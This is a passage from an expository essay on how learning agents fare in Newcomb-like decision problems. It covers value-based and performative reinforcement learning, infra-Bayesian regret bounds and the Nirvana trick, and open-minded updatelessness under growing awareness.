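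Suppose a learner in the Newcomb example starts out taking one box 90 percent of the time. It finds that taking one box pays 9 on average and taking both pays 14, so it takes both more often. As p falls, both estimates fall, but the gap between them stays at 5. The learner ends up always taking both boxes and getting 5, when it could have had 10 by always taking one.

The loss can be much larger. In another of their examples, the first of two acts always gives 1 more reward than the second, but the agent also loses 100 × (p − 1/2)², where p is its probability of choosing the first act. The best policy is to choose the first act 50.5 percent of the time, for an average reward of about 0.5. A value-based learner that keeps exploring can converge only to choosing the first act every time, for a reward of −24.

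The promise example has the same structure. Suppose the agent goes through it many times, and in each round the benefactors read the probability p with which the agent currently keeps its promises, so gifts average 50p. Whatever p is, keeping all three promises in a round reduces the agent's total reward by 30 and doesn't affect the gifts, so the agent ends up with a lower estimate for keeping a promise than for breaking one. It learns by trial and error to break its promises, as a causal decision theorist would choose to do, and the gifts stop.

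In the umbrella case, an agent could build the best policy by choosing the best act for each forecast separately. Value-based learners rely on this method, but it fails here because a reward for the policy arrives whichever act the agent performs. The reward therefore raises the estimates for both acts equally and doesn't change which one looks better.

A learner that stops exploring can, by luck, settle on a policy that the theorem rules out. Suppose it takes both boxes for a while and gets 5 each time, then switches to one box and gets 10 each time. If it never tries both boxes again, it won't find out that taking both would now give 15, so it stays with one box. For such learners, Bell and colleagues prove only that all the acts the final policy selects must give the same reward. Even this weaker condition rules out the best policy in the example with −24, because that policy mixes two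 acts with different rewards.

### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues also prove that a strongly ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy. Such a policy is sometimes optimal. In Death in Damascus, if Death can predict only the man's probability of going to each city, the one ratifiable policy is to choose each city half of the time, and this is also optimal.

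But a learner may never converge. An ε-greedy learner performs the act with the highest estimate, except that with a small probability ε it tries another. It never mixes evenly, so it can't converge in this problem if it keeps exploring. It might still visit each city equally often in the long run, by favouring one for a while and then the other. If surviving is worth 10, mixing evenly earns 5 on average, but the ε-greedy learner earns close to nothing because Death can predict which city it currently favours.

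A softmax learner gives every act some probability, and gives more to acts with higher estimated rewards. A setting called the temperature, which falls over time, controls how even the probabilities are. Bell and colleagues tested this learner on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. The best policy, also the only ratifiable one, is then to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. They tried many cooling speeds, each with at least 20,000 runs of 5,000 rounds. The learner reliably found the best policy as long as the temperature fell slowly enough.

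They also constructed a problem with three acts in which a softmax learner almost surely never converges. The only ratifiable policy selects each act equally often, but near that policy, each act yields more reward the more often the learner selects it, so any small imbalance grows.

They have experiments but no proof for a version of rock-paper-scissors. The opponent chooses each act with the same probability as the learner, who gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Neither a softmax learner nor an ε-greedy learner appeared to settle in five runs each, and the ε-greedy learner alternated between acts in ever longer phases.

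### Giving the credit to the policy

A learner that credits single acts does well against some predictors. If the predictor forecasts each act with 99 percent accuracy, even when the learner chooses at random, taking one box earns an average reward of 9.9 and taking both earns 5.1, so the learner takes one box. Bell and colleagues point out that this version is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. That probably explains why unmodified algorithms in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reached the choice with the highest expected utility in Newcomb's problem. The benefactors in the promise example differ from this predictor because they respond to a disposition, not to single acts.

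An agent with such benefactors can instead record the rewards it gets under each *policy*. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, showed that repeating what has worked well leads to evidential decision theory. Bell and colleagues explain that such results usually assume the learner assigns values directly to the options it chooses among. If it chooses among policies, it converges to the one with the highest expected reward.

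Much of the later work on this problem is called performative reinforcement learning. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Debmalya Mandal and two colleagues, distinguishes two goals. A performatively optimal policy earns the most when each policy is judged in the environment it brings about. A performatively stable policy is the best response to the environment it has brought about, with that environment held fixed. In a problem with one state, performative stability is the same as strong ratifiability. In the Newcomb example, taking one box is optimal and taking both is stable.

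Most algorithms in this field aim for stability. They find the policy that would be best if the environment kept responding as it does to the current policy, adopt that policy, and repeat. In the Newcomb example, the first repetition leads to taking both boxes.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim for the optimal policy instead. Their method shifts the current policy slightly in a random direction, and by the same amount in the opposite direction, then measures what each version earns in the environment it produces. After testing many such pairs, it moves the policy towards the changes that earned more. In the Newcomb example, a learner with p at 0.5 might try 0.6, which earns 8 on average, and 0.4, which earns 7. It would then raise p, even though taking both boxes would have earned 5 more in every round.

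Chen and Huang prove that this method can get arbitrarily close to the best value if three conditions hold. The environment must respond smoothly to changes in the policy, every state must come up often enough, and the learner must receive a large enough bonus for keeping its actions random. The number of policy evaluations grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the accepted error, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many evaluations.

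The bonus also changes which policy counts as best. If the rewards in the Newcomb example are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the theorem requires such a large bonus that the best policy takes one box in only about 52 percent of cases. A much smaller bonus would be enough in a problem this simple, but then the general guarantee wouldn't apply.

*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) avoids assuming a smooth response by letting the learner draw a policy at random from a mixture at the start of each episode. The learner can then always reach a weak, local kind of stability, but in some environments, whatever the mixture, some other policy would do better by a fixed margin. Stability is also the wrong goal for an agent seeking rewards for its disposition, because it compares alternatives only in environments that the agent's existing policies produced.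 The comparison leaves out the response that a new disposition would produce, so taking both boxes still wins in the Newcomb example. Mandal notes that methods for reaching optimal policies all depend on some regularity condition.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that compares whole policies by their worst-case reward. In Newcomb's problem, with 1 in the transparent box and 10 or nothing in the opaque one, the agent took only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55 percent. But it knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so this experiment didn't test learning.

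### What a learner needs from its readers

An agent that scores whole policies needs repetition. Suppose each round of the promise example has one benefactor with probability one half and otherwise none. An agent that keeps its promises gets 70 or −30, averaging 20 with a standard deviation of 50, while one that breaks them always gets 0. After 25 rounds the standard error of the average is 10, so the advantage of 20 is two standard errors and only just distinguishable from chance. In a one-off case such as counterfactual mugging, the agent has no series of rounds to compare.

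When a reward arrives, the agent must also be able to tell which policy earned it. Suppose the agent switches between keeping and breaking its promises every five rounds, and each gift arrives five rounds after the reading. Every gift for keeping promises then arrives while the agent is breaking them, so breaking them seems to be the profitable policy. The agent has to stay with each policy for much longer than the usual delay, but it doesn't have to know when the readings happen.

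A further problem arises if the early benefactors read the agent only once, before its first trial. Their gifts are then the same whatever it tries, so the average for keeping promises is −5. If they instead make a new and accurate prediction for each round, the average is the full +20, even though they settle their gifts before the round begins.

Benefactors can care about situations that never occur. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, considers environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. A value-based learner gets no information about acts in a state it never visits, but an agent that scores whole policies can change what it *would* do there and see whether its rewards change.

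Exploration can interfere with the disposition an agent is trying to test. Suppose a benefactor rewards only agents that would never break a promise. An agent that keeps trying alternatives will occasionally break one, so it gets nothing. Chen and Huang's method always gives every act a nonzero probability, so an agent using it never tries a policy without exceptions and could not discover that such a policy earns a gift.

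An agent that has to act in order to learn can also make mistakes it can't undo. *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* identifies such traps as the main difficulty for these agents, so it considers environments in which the best value is still achievable after any finite sequence of acts. For any countable class of these environments, a single policy achieves the best possible value in each of them. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) adds conditions under which an agent can still learn to act optimally from some point on, even when the best overall value is out of reach. A benefactor who never forgives a broken promise is a trap for an agent that experiments with breaking one. Parfit's traveller is in a worse position, because she would have to be left in the desert to find out what her disposition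 leads to.

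## Infra-Bayesian agents: guarantees without a full model of the future

Most guarantees for learners hold only if the true environment belongs to a class that the agent can describe completely. An agent with unknown benefactors can rarely count on this. A benefactor who works through the agent's whole reasoning is at least as complex as the agent, so the agent cannot model that benefactor completely. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, make a similar point about the physical world, which is computationally far more complex than any agent acting in it. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* lists decision theory problems among the cases where none of the agent's hypotheses is true.

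Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents that lack a full model of the future. Its hypotheses can leave parts of the world unspecified, and the agent looks for a policy that does well whatever happens in those parts. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel (writing as Diffractor) and Kosoy say that the theory also leads naturally to an implementation of updateless decision theory.

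### Hypotheses with gaps

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) explains the basic idea with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, the other 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. People usually put the same value on a $100 bet on red and a $100 bet on black from the same urn, but value both bets on the second urn less. No single probability of red can explain this, because the two bets on an urn would together be worth $100, so if they were equal, each would be worth $50 on either urn. The lower values make sense if someone's belief about the second urn is a *set* of probabilities, such as 0.4 to 0.6, and she values each bet by its worst case. Each bet on the second urn is then worth $40, compared with $50 for the first.

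A credal set is a set of probability distributions that includes its own boundary and every mixture of its members. Adding the boundary and the mixtures to a set never changes the worst case, so this requirement costs nothing. An agent whose belief is the credal set κ picks the act with the highest value of

min over ν in κ of E_ν[r(a, s)]

Here a is the act, s is the unknown state of the world, r is the reward, and E_ν is the expectation under the distribution ν. To choose a policy, the agent uses a hypothesis that assigns each policy a credal set over possible courses of events.

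In the promise example, one agent was undecided because it could only narrow the expected number of benefactors to between 0.1 and 0.9. Under the worst-case rule, it breaks its promises, because keeping them is worth −20 in the worst case and breaking them is worth 0. It would keep them only if the lower limit were above 0.3.

A hypothesis can describe some features of the environment and leave others unspecified. In one of Kosoy's examples, a program sets the traffic lights in a small city. It assumes that the total number of trips to the beach and the cinema is constant on average, but it assumes nothing about how people divide their trips between the two. Their choices may depend on the weather, the films showing or the lights themselves. The program can still learn the total and find the light timings with the best guaranteed result.

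An agent with several hypotheses can give each a probability and average their worst cases, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose that under hypothesis A, the expected number of benefactors is between 0.4 and 0.9, and they reward only promise-keepers. Under hypothesis B, gifts don't depend on the agent's policy and may not come at all. The agent gives A a probability of 0.8.

| Policy | Worst case under A | Worst case under B | Average |
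|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the promises | 40 − 30 = +10 | −30 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = +2 |
| Break them | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent keeps its promises, as it would whenever the probability of A is above 0.75. It assigns a probability to each hypothesis but not to what the hypothesis leaves open. The usual defence of this is that the full truth is too complex to be among the hypotheses, but a coarse description of it may be. The probabilities then express how much it matters to do well under each description.

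### Modelling a predictor by what it might have assumed

Hypothesis A states directly how gifts depend on the agent's policy. In the standard model of learning, though, an environment responds only to what the agent has done so far. Kosoy and Appel fit predictors into this model with a device they call the Nirvana trick. The hypothesis contains one environment for each policy that the predictor might have assumed, and it doesn't say which environment is real. If the agent ever acts against the assumed policy, it receives unlimited reward. For Newcomb's problem, this gives the following payoffs:

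| | Predictor assumed one box | Predictor assumed both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | unlimited | 1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | unlimited | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The agent takes one box. If the ordinary payoffs of 0 and 1,001,000 replaced the unlimited rewards, the worst cases would be 0 for taking one box and 1,000 for taking both, and the agent would take both. Because the agent considers only the worst case, giving unlimited rewards in the environments where the predictor is wrong has the same effect as excluding those environments. The agent doesn't expect to receive the unlimited reward.

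The hypothesis doesn't describe how the predictor works or when it made the forecast. In the promise example, if the benefactors predict accurately, keeping the promises is worth 50 − 30 = +20 in the worst case, and breaking them is worth 0 because benefactors who expect that give nothing. These values are the same even if all the benefactors made their predictions before the agent existed.

Brittany Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* gives a newer version without unlimited rewards. Outcomes have losses between 0 (the best) and 1 (the worst). If the agent acts against the assumed policy, that course of events stops and its probability drops out of the calculation, so it adds no loss. The probabilities can then add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the probability of a logical contradiction.

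Gelb works through counterfactual mugging in this way. Winning $10,000 has a loss of 0, paying $100 has a loss of 1, and getting nothing has a loss of about 0.990. If an agent pays and Omega assumed it would, its expected loss is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it pays but Omega assumed it would refuse, heads contributes 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495 and tails contributes nothing, because paying contradicts the assumption. The worst-case expected loss is therefore 0.5 for an agent that pays and 0.990 for one that refuses, so paying is better.

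### Remembering the branches that did not happen

These calculations take place before the coin lands. An agent that then updated in the ordinary way would consider only the loss of $100 and refuse to pay. With sets of probabilities, ordinary updating can make an agent abandon its plan even when nobody is predicting what the agent will do.

Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent gets $90 whatever it does. Otherwise, the agent learns only that the ball isn't yellow and must bet on red or black, winning $90 if it is right. If there are y yellow balls, a plan to bet on red is worth 30 + y dollars, which is $30 in the worst case. A plan to bet on black is worth (60 − y) + y dollars, which is always $60, so the agent plans to bet on black. It then learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it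 updates each distribution in the ordinary way, red is worth at least $30, but black could be worth nothing, because all 60 of the balls that aren't red might be yellow, so the agent switches to red.

When an infra-Bayesian agent updates, it removes the branches that the observation rules out from each distribution in its set, but keeps the value it would have received in them as a fixed offset. It doesn't rescale the remaining probabilities separately for each distribution. In the urn example, the offset is y dollars, so black is still worth 60 and red 30 in the worst case. Aryal and colleagues call the combination of a probabilistic part and an offset an a-measure. *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* describes a function g that represents how much the agent cares about what happens in regions its evidence has made very unlikely or impossible. If g is zero, the rule is close to ordinary Bayesian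 updating.

The agent's later choices agree with its original policy because learning moves value between the probabilistic part and the offset without changing their total, which always equals what the policy was worth at the start.

The same calculation works for counterfactual mugging with the Nirvana trick. After the coin lands tails, the agent still considers two environments. If Omega assumed the agent would pay, the offset is 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000, so paying is worth 5,000 − 50 = 4,950 and refusing brings unlimited reward. If Omega assumed the agent would refuse, the offset is 0, so refusing is worth 0 and paying brings unlimited reward. The worst cases are 4,950 for paying and 0 for refusing, the same as before the toss.

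This agent never wants to depart from its policy, so it doesn't face the compliance problem. But it avoids the problem only because it still counts $10,000 from a branch it knows didn't happen. Anyone who thinks paying Omega is irrational can object to the update rule for the same reason. The rule also requires the agent to keep track of what it would have received in every branch it has ruled out.

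### Regret and learnability

So far, the agent has known which hypotheses to consider and how much weight to give them. Appel and Kosoy ask how well it can do if it has to learn which hypothesis is true. In each of T rounds, it chooses an option, observes something and gets a reward between 0 and 1. A model M assigns a credal set to each option. The environment may use a different distribution from that set every round, and may choose it in response to everything that has happened. The regret of a learning algorithm against M is

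REG(M, T) = max over environments that fit M of [T × v(M) − E(total reward)]

where v(M) is the highest expected reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew M. Regret therefore measures how far the learner falls short of an agent that knew M from the start. A class of models is learnable if some algorithm keeps its regret against every model in the class from growing faster than Tᵖ, for some p below 1. The average shortfall per round then goes to zero.

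If several models are true, low regret against all of them means doing about as well as the most favourable one guarantees. Kosoy uses this to solve XOR blackmail in a discussion of the post in which Finnveden (2019), in *Formalising decision theory is hard*, surveys the field's open problems. Suppose that termites infest the agent's house in 1 percent of rounds and cost it $1,000,000, and that the letter demands $1,000. Two hypotheses fit what happens:

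- The rate of termites is 1 percent whatever the agent does. By refusing to pay, the agent can guarantee an average loss of no more than $10,000 per round.
- If the agent pays, there will be no termites. The agent will never observe anything that refutes this, because a letter reaches an agent that pays only when there are no termites. But the hypothesis doesn't say that a letter will come, so it can't rule out a loss of $1,000,000 in every round.

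An agent that pays loses 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990 per round on average. This is worse than the first hypothesis guarantees, so an agent with low regret must learn to refuse. The second hypothesis has no influence because the reward it guarantees is so low. Kosoy states the first hypothesis as holding whether or not a letter has arrived. That can't be literally right, because an agent that refuses gets a letter only when termites are coming, but the argument works if the hypothesis is about the overall rate of termites. Gelb's version avoids this problem by including the assumed policy in each hypothesis, and it also recommends refusing.

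Gelb notes that a learner whose hypotheses include the model of Newcomb's problem must learn to take one box to have low regret. Value-based learners, by contrast, can abandon the best policy even after starting close to it. In Appel and Kosoy's framework, an option can also be a whole policy, as in their analysis of tasks with several steps. The credal set for a policy can then include the rewards it earns from people who read it.

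Kosoy's 2024 thesis proves that regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds for a family of problems that includes the traffic lights. A hundred times as many rounds therefore leads to about ten times the total regret, and the average regret per round falls to about a tenth. In 2025, Appel and Kosoy improved the bound's dependence on Z, the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses, from Z² to Z. For tasks with H steps per episode, S possible states and A possible acts, they also show that the agent's regret over T episodes is at most about H × √(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best previous bound grew as T to the power 2/3.

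Appel and Kosoy's learner estimates outcomes with a kind of prediction market, an idea they take partly from work on logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor that would reliably make money if the hypothesis were true and the market's estimates contradicted it. Another bettor profits if the market overestimates rewards. The algorithm sets prices so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can then keep winning, so the estimates can't stay badly wrong. For a finite set of hypotheses, the bound on the estimation error grows only with the logarithm of their number, so adding hypotheses requires little extra data, though it may require much more computation. Appel and Kosoy say that their algorithm for tasks with several steps isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can match its bound.

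These bounds are also weaker than they may sound, because they compare the learner with what it could have *guaranteed*. Much other work on hostile environments compares it with the best fixed choice in hindsight, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) points out that the guaranteed value is an easier target. Appel and Kosoy chose it because, in some of the environments they consider, regret measured in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode for any algorithm.

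### Pseudocausality

The Nirvana trick removes a mistaken prediction only if the agent gets a chance to act against it. In one version of transparent Newcomb, the predictor fills the large box only if the agent would leave the small one on seeing the large one full. Suppose the agent would leave the small box, but the predictor assumed that it wouldn't. The agent then sees an empty box and has no chance to contradict the prediction, so this environment remains the worst case. Gelb finds that a learner can have low regret here whatever it would do with a full box. It learns to expect an empty box and takes the $1,000.

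A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that every suboptimal policy can lead to a situation where the agent acts differently than π* would. Transparent Newcomb is not pseudocausal. An agent that always takes both boxes only ever sees the large box empty. An agent with the best policy could also take both boxes on seeing the large one empty, yet always taking both earns $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

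According to Gelb, the pseudocausal problems include the ordinary Newcomb problem, XOR blackmail, counterfactual mugging and the version of transparent Newcomb in which the predictor asks about an empty box. By a theorem in the post, policies that are optimal in the infra-Bayesian model of a pseudocausal problem also become optimal in the original problem as the agent's discount factor approaches 1.

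Parfit's hitchhiker is not pseudocausal if the driver never makes a mistake. She leaves behind any traveller who would refuse to pay, and in the desert that traveller acts just as a paying traveller would. The promise example is pseudocausal as long as the promises fall due whether or not any gifts arrive, because an agent that breaks its promises then acts differently from one that keeps them, even if neither receives a gift. If a promise fell due only after a gift, a benefactor who wrongly expected the agent to break it would withhold the gift and never discover the mistake, so the agent could not count on receiving it.

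Occasional mistakes by the predictor can solve the problem. Suppose that when she expects an agent to take both boxes, she still fills the large one 1 percent of the time. An agent that would leave the small box then has a 1 percent chance in each round of proving her wrong. If in every round she wrongly expects it to take both, the probability that it has never proved her wrong is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, after 100 rounds, and keeps falling. Eventually this wrong expectation is no longer the worst case, and the best policy is to leave the small box whenever the large one is full. In a single round, the mistakes aren't enough to make this policy better than taking both. A driver who is right 99 percent of the time would therefore help Parfit's traveller only if the traveller could be stranded repeatedly.

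### What caution costs

The worst-case rule can lead an agent to pass up very likely rewards. If the agent in the promise example can't rule out that the expected number of benefactors is 0.29, it breaks its promises, even if the number could also be 5. If a hypothesis doesn't limit the number of hostile readers, the agent evaluates its policy as if there were as many as would make that policy worst, so it needs a reason to believe that hostile readers are rare.

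A less cautious rule is to minimise the greatest possible regret. If the expected number of benefactors is between 0.1 and 0.9, keeping the promises could turn out up to 20 worse than breaking them, and breaking them up to 60 worse than keeping them, so the agent would keep them. A reader of Gelb's post raised a weighted version of this rule from Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung. The reply was that minimising regret in this way doesn't work well with learning, because regret against a hostile environment becomes intractable when acts have lasting effects.

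A hypothesis helps only if it guarantees something and the learner gets feedback that lets it test the hypothesis. Kosoy reports that hypotheses which only put a limit on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds. "Promise-keepers receive at least 40 on average" is one such hypothesis. She also stresses that in her setting the agent needs to observe more than the reward. An agent would probably learn faster if it could also see who gave each gift and why.

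None of these bounds covers traps, where an agent can do itself permanent harm. In Appel and Kosoy's result for tasks with several steps, the agent gets a fresh start in each episode, so one bad decision can't ruin all the later episodes. A benefactor who never forgives a broken promise would rule out that fresh start. Kosoy accepts that traps can cause permanent harm, but regards them as a separate problem.

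### Demski's objections

In the 2019 discussion of Finnveden's post, before the theory had its present form, Kosoy argued that the question of how to choose can't be separated from that of how to learn. For example, an agent in Newcomb's problem must have learned somehow that the predictor is reliable. She had doubts about counterfactual mugging because she didn't see how an agent could learn from experience how Omega responds to a choice the agent would have made in another branch. If the agent could bind itself in advance, it could test Omega's response. Gelb's later model includes hypotheses about such an Omega, but the agent still needs to have one of them in its set.

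Demski worried that an agent that binds itself before it knows much could be stuck with a foolish commitment forever. Kosoy replied that commitments should expire after a finite time, and that the agent might choose the time limit itself. Demski thought this could bring back policy selection's problem of deciding how early to settle on a policy.

Kosoy and Demski disagreed most about an agent that meets a slow predictor and cares little about the future. If the predictor learns only from past rounds, taking both boxes now costs the agent only later rewards. Kosoy held that the agent should then take both, since it does better by its own values. Demski agreed, but proposed a variant in which the predictor could study the agent's code before the first round. An agent that settled early on taking one box would then find the box full even in that round, so its impatience would be no reason to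 take both. Kosoy asked how the agent could know that the predictor would be right the first time. If the agent had met many predictors before, it would have learned from them that taking one box leads to a full box.

She later described how an agent could learn to make itself predictable. The agent plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a predictor that simulates it at the start of each round and copies the move it predicts. The simulation works only if the agent doesn't run programs that need more computation than the predictor has. The agent can learn the hypothesis "if I avoid such programs and cooperate, the predictor will cooperate", which guarantees the reward for mutual cooperation. If the predictor can't be exploited, the agent can't do better, so it learns to cooperate. It doesn't need to know how the predictor works. A hypothesis that described the predictor exactly but left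 out the agent's own internal state would guarantee only the reward for mutual defection. This approach works well for an agent that meets such predictors often, but an agent that meets one only once still has to start with the right hypothesis.

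## Open-minded updatelessness: situations nobody had thought of

An agent that has never conceived of a certain kind of reader starts with no hypothesis about such readers. This is especially awkward for an updateless agent, which keeps judging its policies by a prior that omits them even after it has met one. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes a way for the agent to correct its prior and remain updateless.

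### Learning a fact and conceiving of a possibility

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), describe someone deciding whether to go to a cinema that shows one foreign film each evening. She thinks the film will be French or German, and a thriller or a comedy. She considers German twice as likely as French and has no view about the genre. She might then learn that the film isn't French, or it might occur to her that the film could be a drama.

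| Possibility | Before | After learning "not French" | After thinking of dramas |
|---|---|---|---|
| French thriller | 1/6 | 0 | ? |
| French comedy | 1/6 | 0 | ? |
| German thriller | 1/3 | 1/2 | ? |
| German comedy | 1/3 | 1/2 | ? |
| French drama | not considered | not considered | ? |
| German drama | not considered | not considered | ? |

When she learns a fact, she rules out some possibilities on her list and shares their probability among the rest. When her awareness grows, the list itself changes, and the usual rule for learning doesn't determine what she should put in the last column. Meacham illustrates the problem in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* with a scientist who gives one theory a probability of 0.4 and its only known rival 0.6. Because these add up to 1, a scientist who follows the usual rule must give a third theory a probability of zero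 forever, however attractive it is.

Steele and Stefánsson call adding dramas an expansion, because the old list was incomplete. If she had instead realised that the film's language could be easy or difficult, each old possibility would have split in two, which they call a refinement.

An agent can reserve some probability for a catch-all, the philosophers' term for "something I haven't thought of". De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the standard theory along these lines and holds that all awareness growth is an increase in one's ability to tell possibilities apart. A catch-all can make an agent more careful about binding itself. But when the agent conceives of a specific new possibility, it still has to decide how much of the reserved probability to give it and whether to reconsider its plans.

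Some agents can reconsider without difficulty. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes a barley farmer whose crop comes out deformed. A neighbour explains that a fungus caused the damage and that fungicide would have prevented it. The farmer had heard of neither. In simulations, agents that learned from their own trials and from an expert's advice converged on the best policy, even though they started out unaware of factors it depended on. But unlike the farmer, an agent facing predictors has a reason to stick to an old plan, because predictors respond to its policy and a fungus doesn't.

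### From the old plan to a new one

Macé and colleagues worry that advanced AI systems might hurry to bind themselves before their rivals do, and so before they have thought of everything that matters. They call an updateless agent closed-minded if it ignores awareness growth and carries on with its plan. This isn't always possible, since the agent may discover a rule that forbids the very act it planned. An open-minded agent proceeds as follows:

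1. It starts with a prior over the possibilities it is aware of and follows the plan that is best by that prior. Macé and colleagues call this starting point "time 0".
2. When it conceives of something new, it works out what prior it should have had at time 0 if it had already been aware of everything it is aware of now.
3. It discards any plan that conflicts with what it has already done.
4. It follows the best remaining plan by the new prior. If that is the old plan, it keeps its commitment.

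Macé and colleagues illustrate this with a game of Chicken in which a predictor moves first and Alice sees the move before making her own. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare. A normal predictor foresees her policy perfectly. He swerves if she would respond to a dare by daring, and he dares if she would respond by swerving.

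At first, Alice has thought only of normal predictors, so she plans to dare whatever happens. Then the predictor dares, which her prior had ruled out. It now occurs to her that some predictors may be "crazy" and dare whatever her policy is. If p is the probability of a crazy predictor in her revised prior, her two policies are worth

U(answer a dare by daring) = (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−10) = −10p

U(answer a dare by swerving) = −1

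So she should swerve if p is above 1/10. If she thinks she should have given both types equal probability, p is 1/2, so daring is worth −5 and she drops her commitment.

| Agent | If p is 1/2 | If p is 1/20 |
|---|---|---|
| Never revises | dares, −5 | dares, −0.5 |
| Open-minded | swerves, −1 | dares, −0.5 |
| Revises on all evidence | swerves, −1 | swerves, −1 |

The agent in the last row takes the predictor's dare as given and avoids the crash whatever p is. Normal predictors know this, so they always dare against it. In each column, the open-minded agent does as well, judged by the new prior, as the better of the other two agents.

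In the second column, though, open-minded Alice is certain to crash. A normal predictor would have foreseen that she would dare and would have swerved, so this one must be crazy. She can work this out, but she doesn't let it affect her choice. The predictor's dare gave her the idea that a predictor could be crazy, but she doesn't also treat it as evidence that this one is. Anyone who thought it absurd to take the box with the bomb will think this absurd too.

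### Probabilities for the longer list

Everything now depends on the new prior. The economists Karni and Vierø proposed a rule that disturbs the old probabilities as little as possible, which they call reverse Bayesianism. If A and B are incompatible, and the agent already gave each of them some probability, the ratio between the two stays the same when awareness grows:

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

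Here P gives the probabilities before the change, and P⁺ gives those after it. Steele and Stefánsson restrict the rule to simple propositions that don't contain "not". Otherwise "thriller" and "not a thriller" would have to keep their old probabilities, even though "not a thriller" now covers dramas as well. In the cinema case, German must stay twice as likely as French, and thrillers as likely as comedies. The rule leaves open how likely a drama is. Meacham's scientist could give her third theory 0.2 and the old ones 0.32 and 0.48, or she could give it 0.9 and the old ones 0.04 and 0.06.

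Steele and Stefánsson argue that even this modest rule fails in general, because becoming aware of a new possibility can make one old possibility more likely relative to another. Suppose you see your partner, who was supposed to be working late, going into your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. You now find an affair less likely *relative to* their being just good friends, although you had already considered both.

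A defender could say that your awareness first grows, leaving the old ratios the same, and that you then learn something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens in the second step for you to learn from. This seems right, and it matters for agents with unknown readers, because an agent that conceives of a new kind of benefactor may well change its mind about how common the familiar kind is.

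*Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich, 2018) derives a similar rule from an agent's preferences. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if someone's preferences between acts satisfy certain axioms, she chooses as though she had probabilities for states of the world and utilities for outcomes, and maximized expected utility. Savage took the lists of states and outcomes as fixed, but Dietrich lets them vary and allows them to be incomplete or too coarse. For example, a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island may not have thought of tsunamis, or may have thought of them without distinguishing the directions they could come from.

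Dietrich gives six axioms and proves that preferences satisfy them exactly when the agent maximizes expected utility at every level of awareness and obeys three rules as its awareness changes:

- The utilities of outcomes that stay on the list change only in scale and zero point, much as temperatures do between Celsius and Fahrenheit.
- The probabilities of events that stay on the list all change by the same factor.
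- There are enough events whose probabilities never change, like the results of a fair lottery.

If awareness never changes, the theorem reduces to Savage's. The second rule is close to reverse Bayesianism and, like it, doesn't assign a probability to new possibilities. The first rule likewise doesn't assign a utility to new outcomes. Savage's states also can't depend on what the agent does, so to describe a predictor in this framework, each state would have to specify how the predictor responds to every policy. Dietrich doesn't address whether an agent should count the observation that made it aware of a possibility as evidence for that possibility. An open-minded agent needs to settle this before it can use its new probabilities.

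### Opponents who decide what the agent thinks of

With p at 1/2, a normal predictor gains from Alice's open-mindedness. He knows that if he dares, she will think of crazy predictors and swerve, so he dares. She gets −1 against him, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary does best by making it aware of something, and the agent then does worse against that adversary than it would have done under its old plan.

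They also describe an agent that revises its plans only when doing so doesn't make it exploitable. In this game, the agent sticks to daring, which is worth −5 by its own revised prior. Macé and colleagues think the agent puts too much weight on not being exploited, and accept that an agent with the best plan will sometimes lose to a clever opponent.

In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, the writer who first described such races to commit doubted that the proposal helps, because agents could do outlandish things to make each other aware of new possibilities. For example, someone could threaten an open-minded agent that had never thought of threats, and the agent would become aware of them and give in. The reply was that an agent aware of crazy predictors from the start would also have given in, so the earlier ignorance didn't leave the agent worse off. On this view, others can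 gain only by telling the agent things it would have wanted to know.

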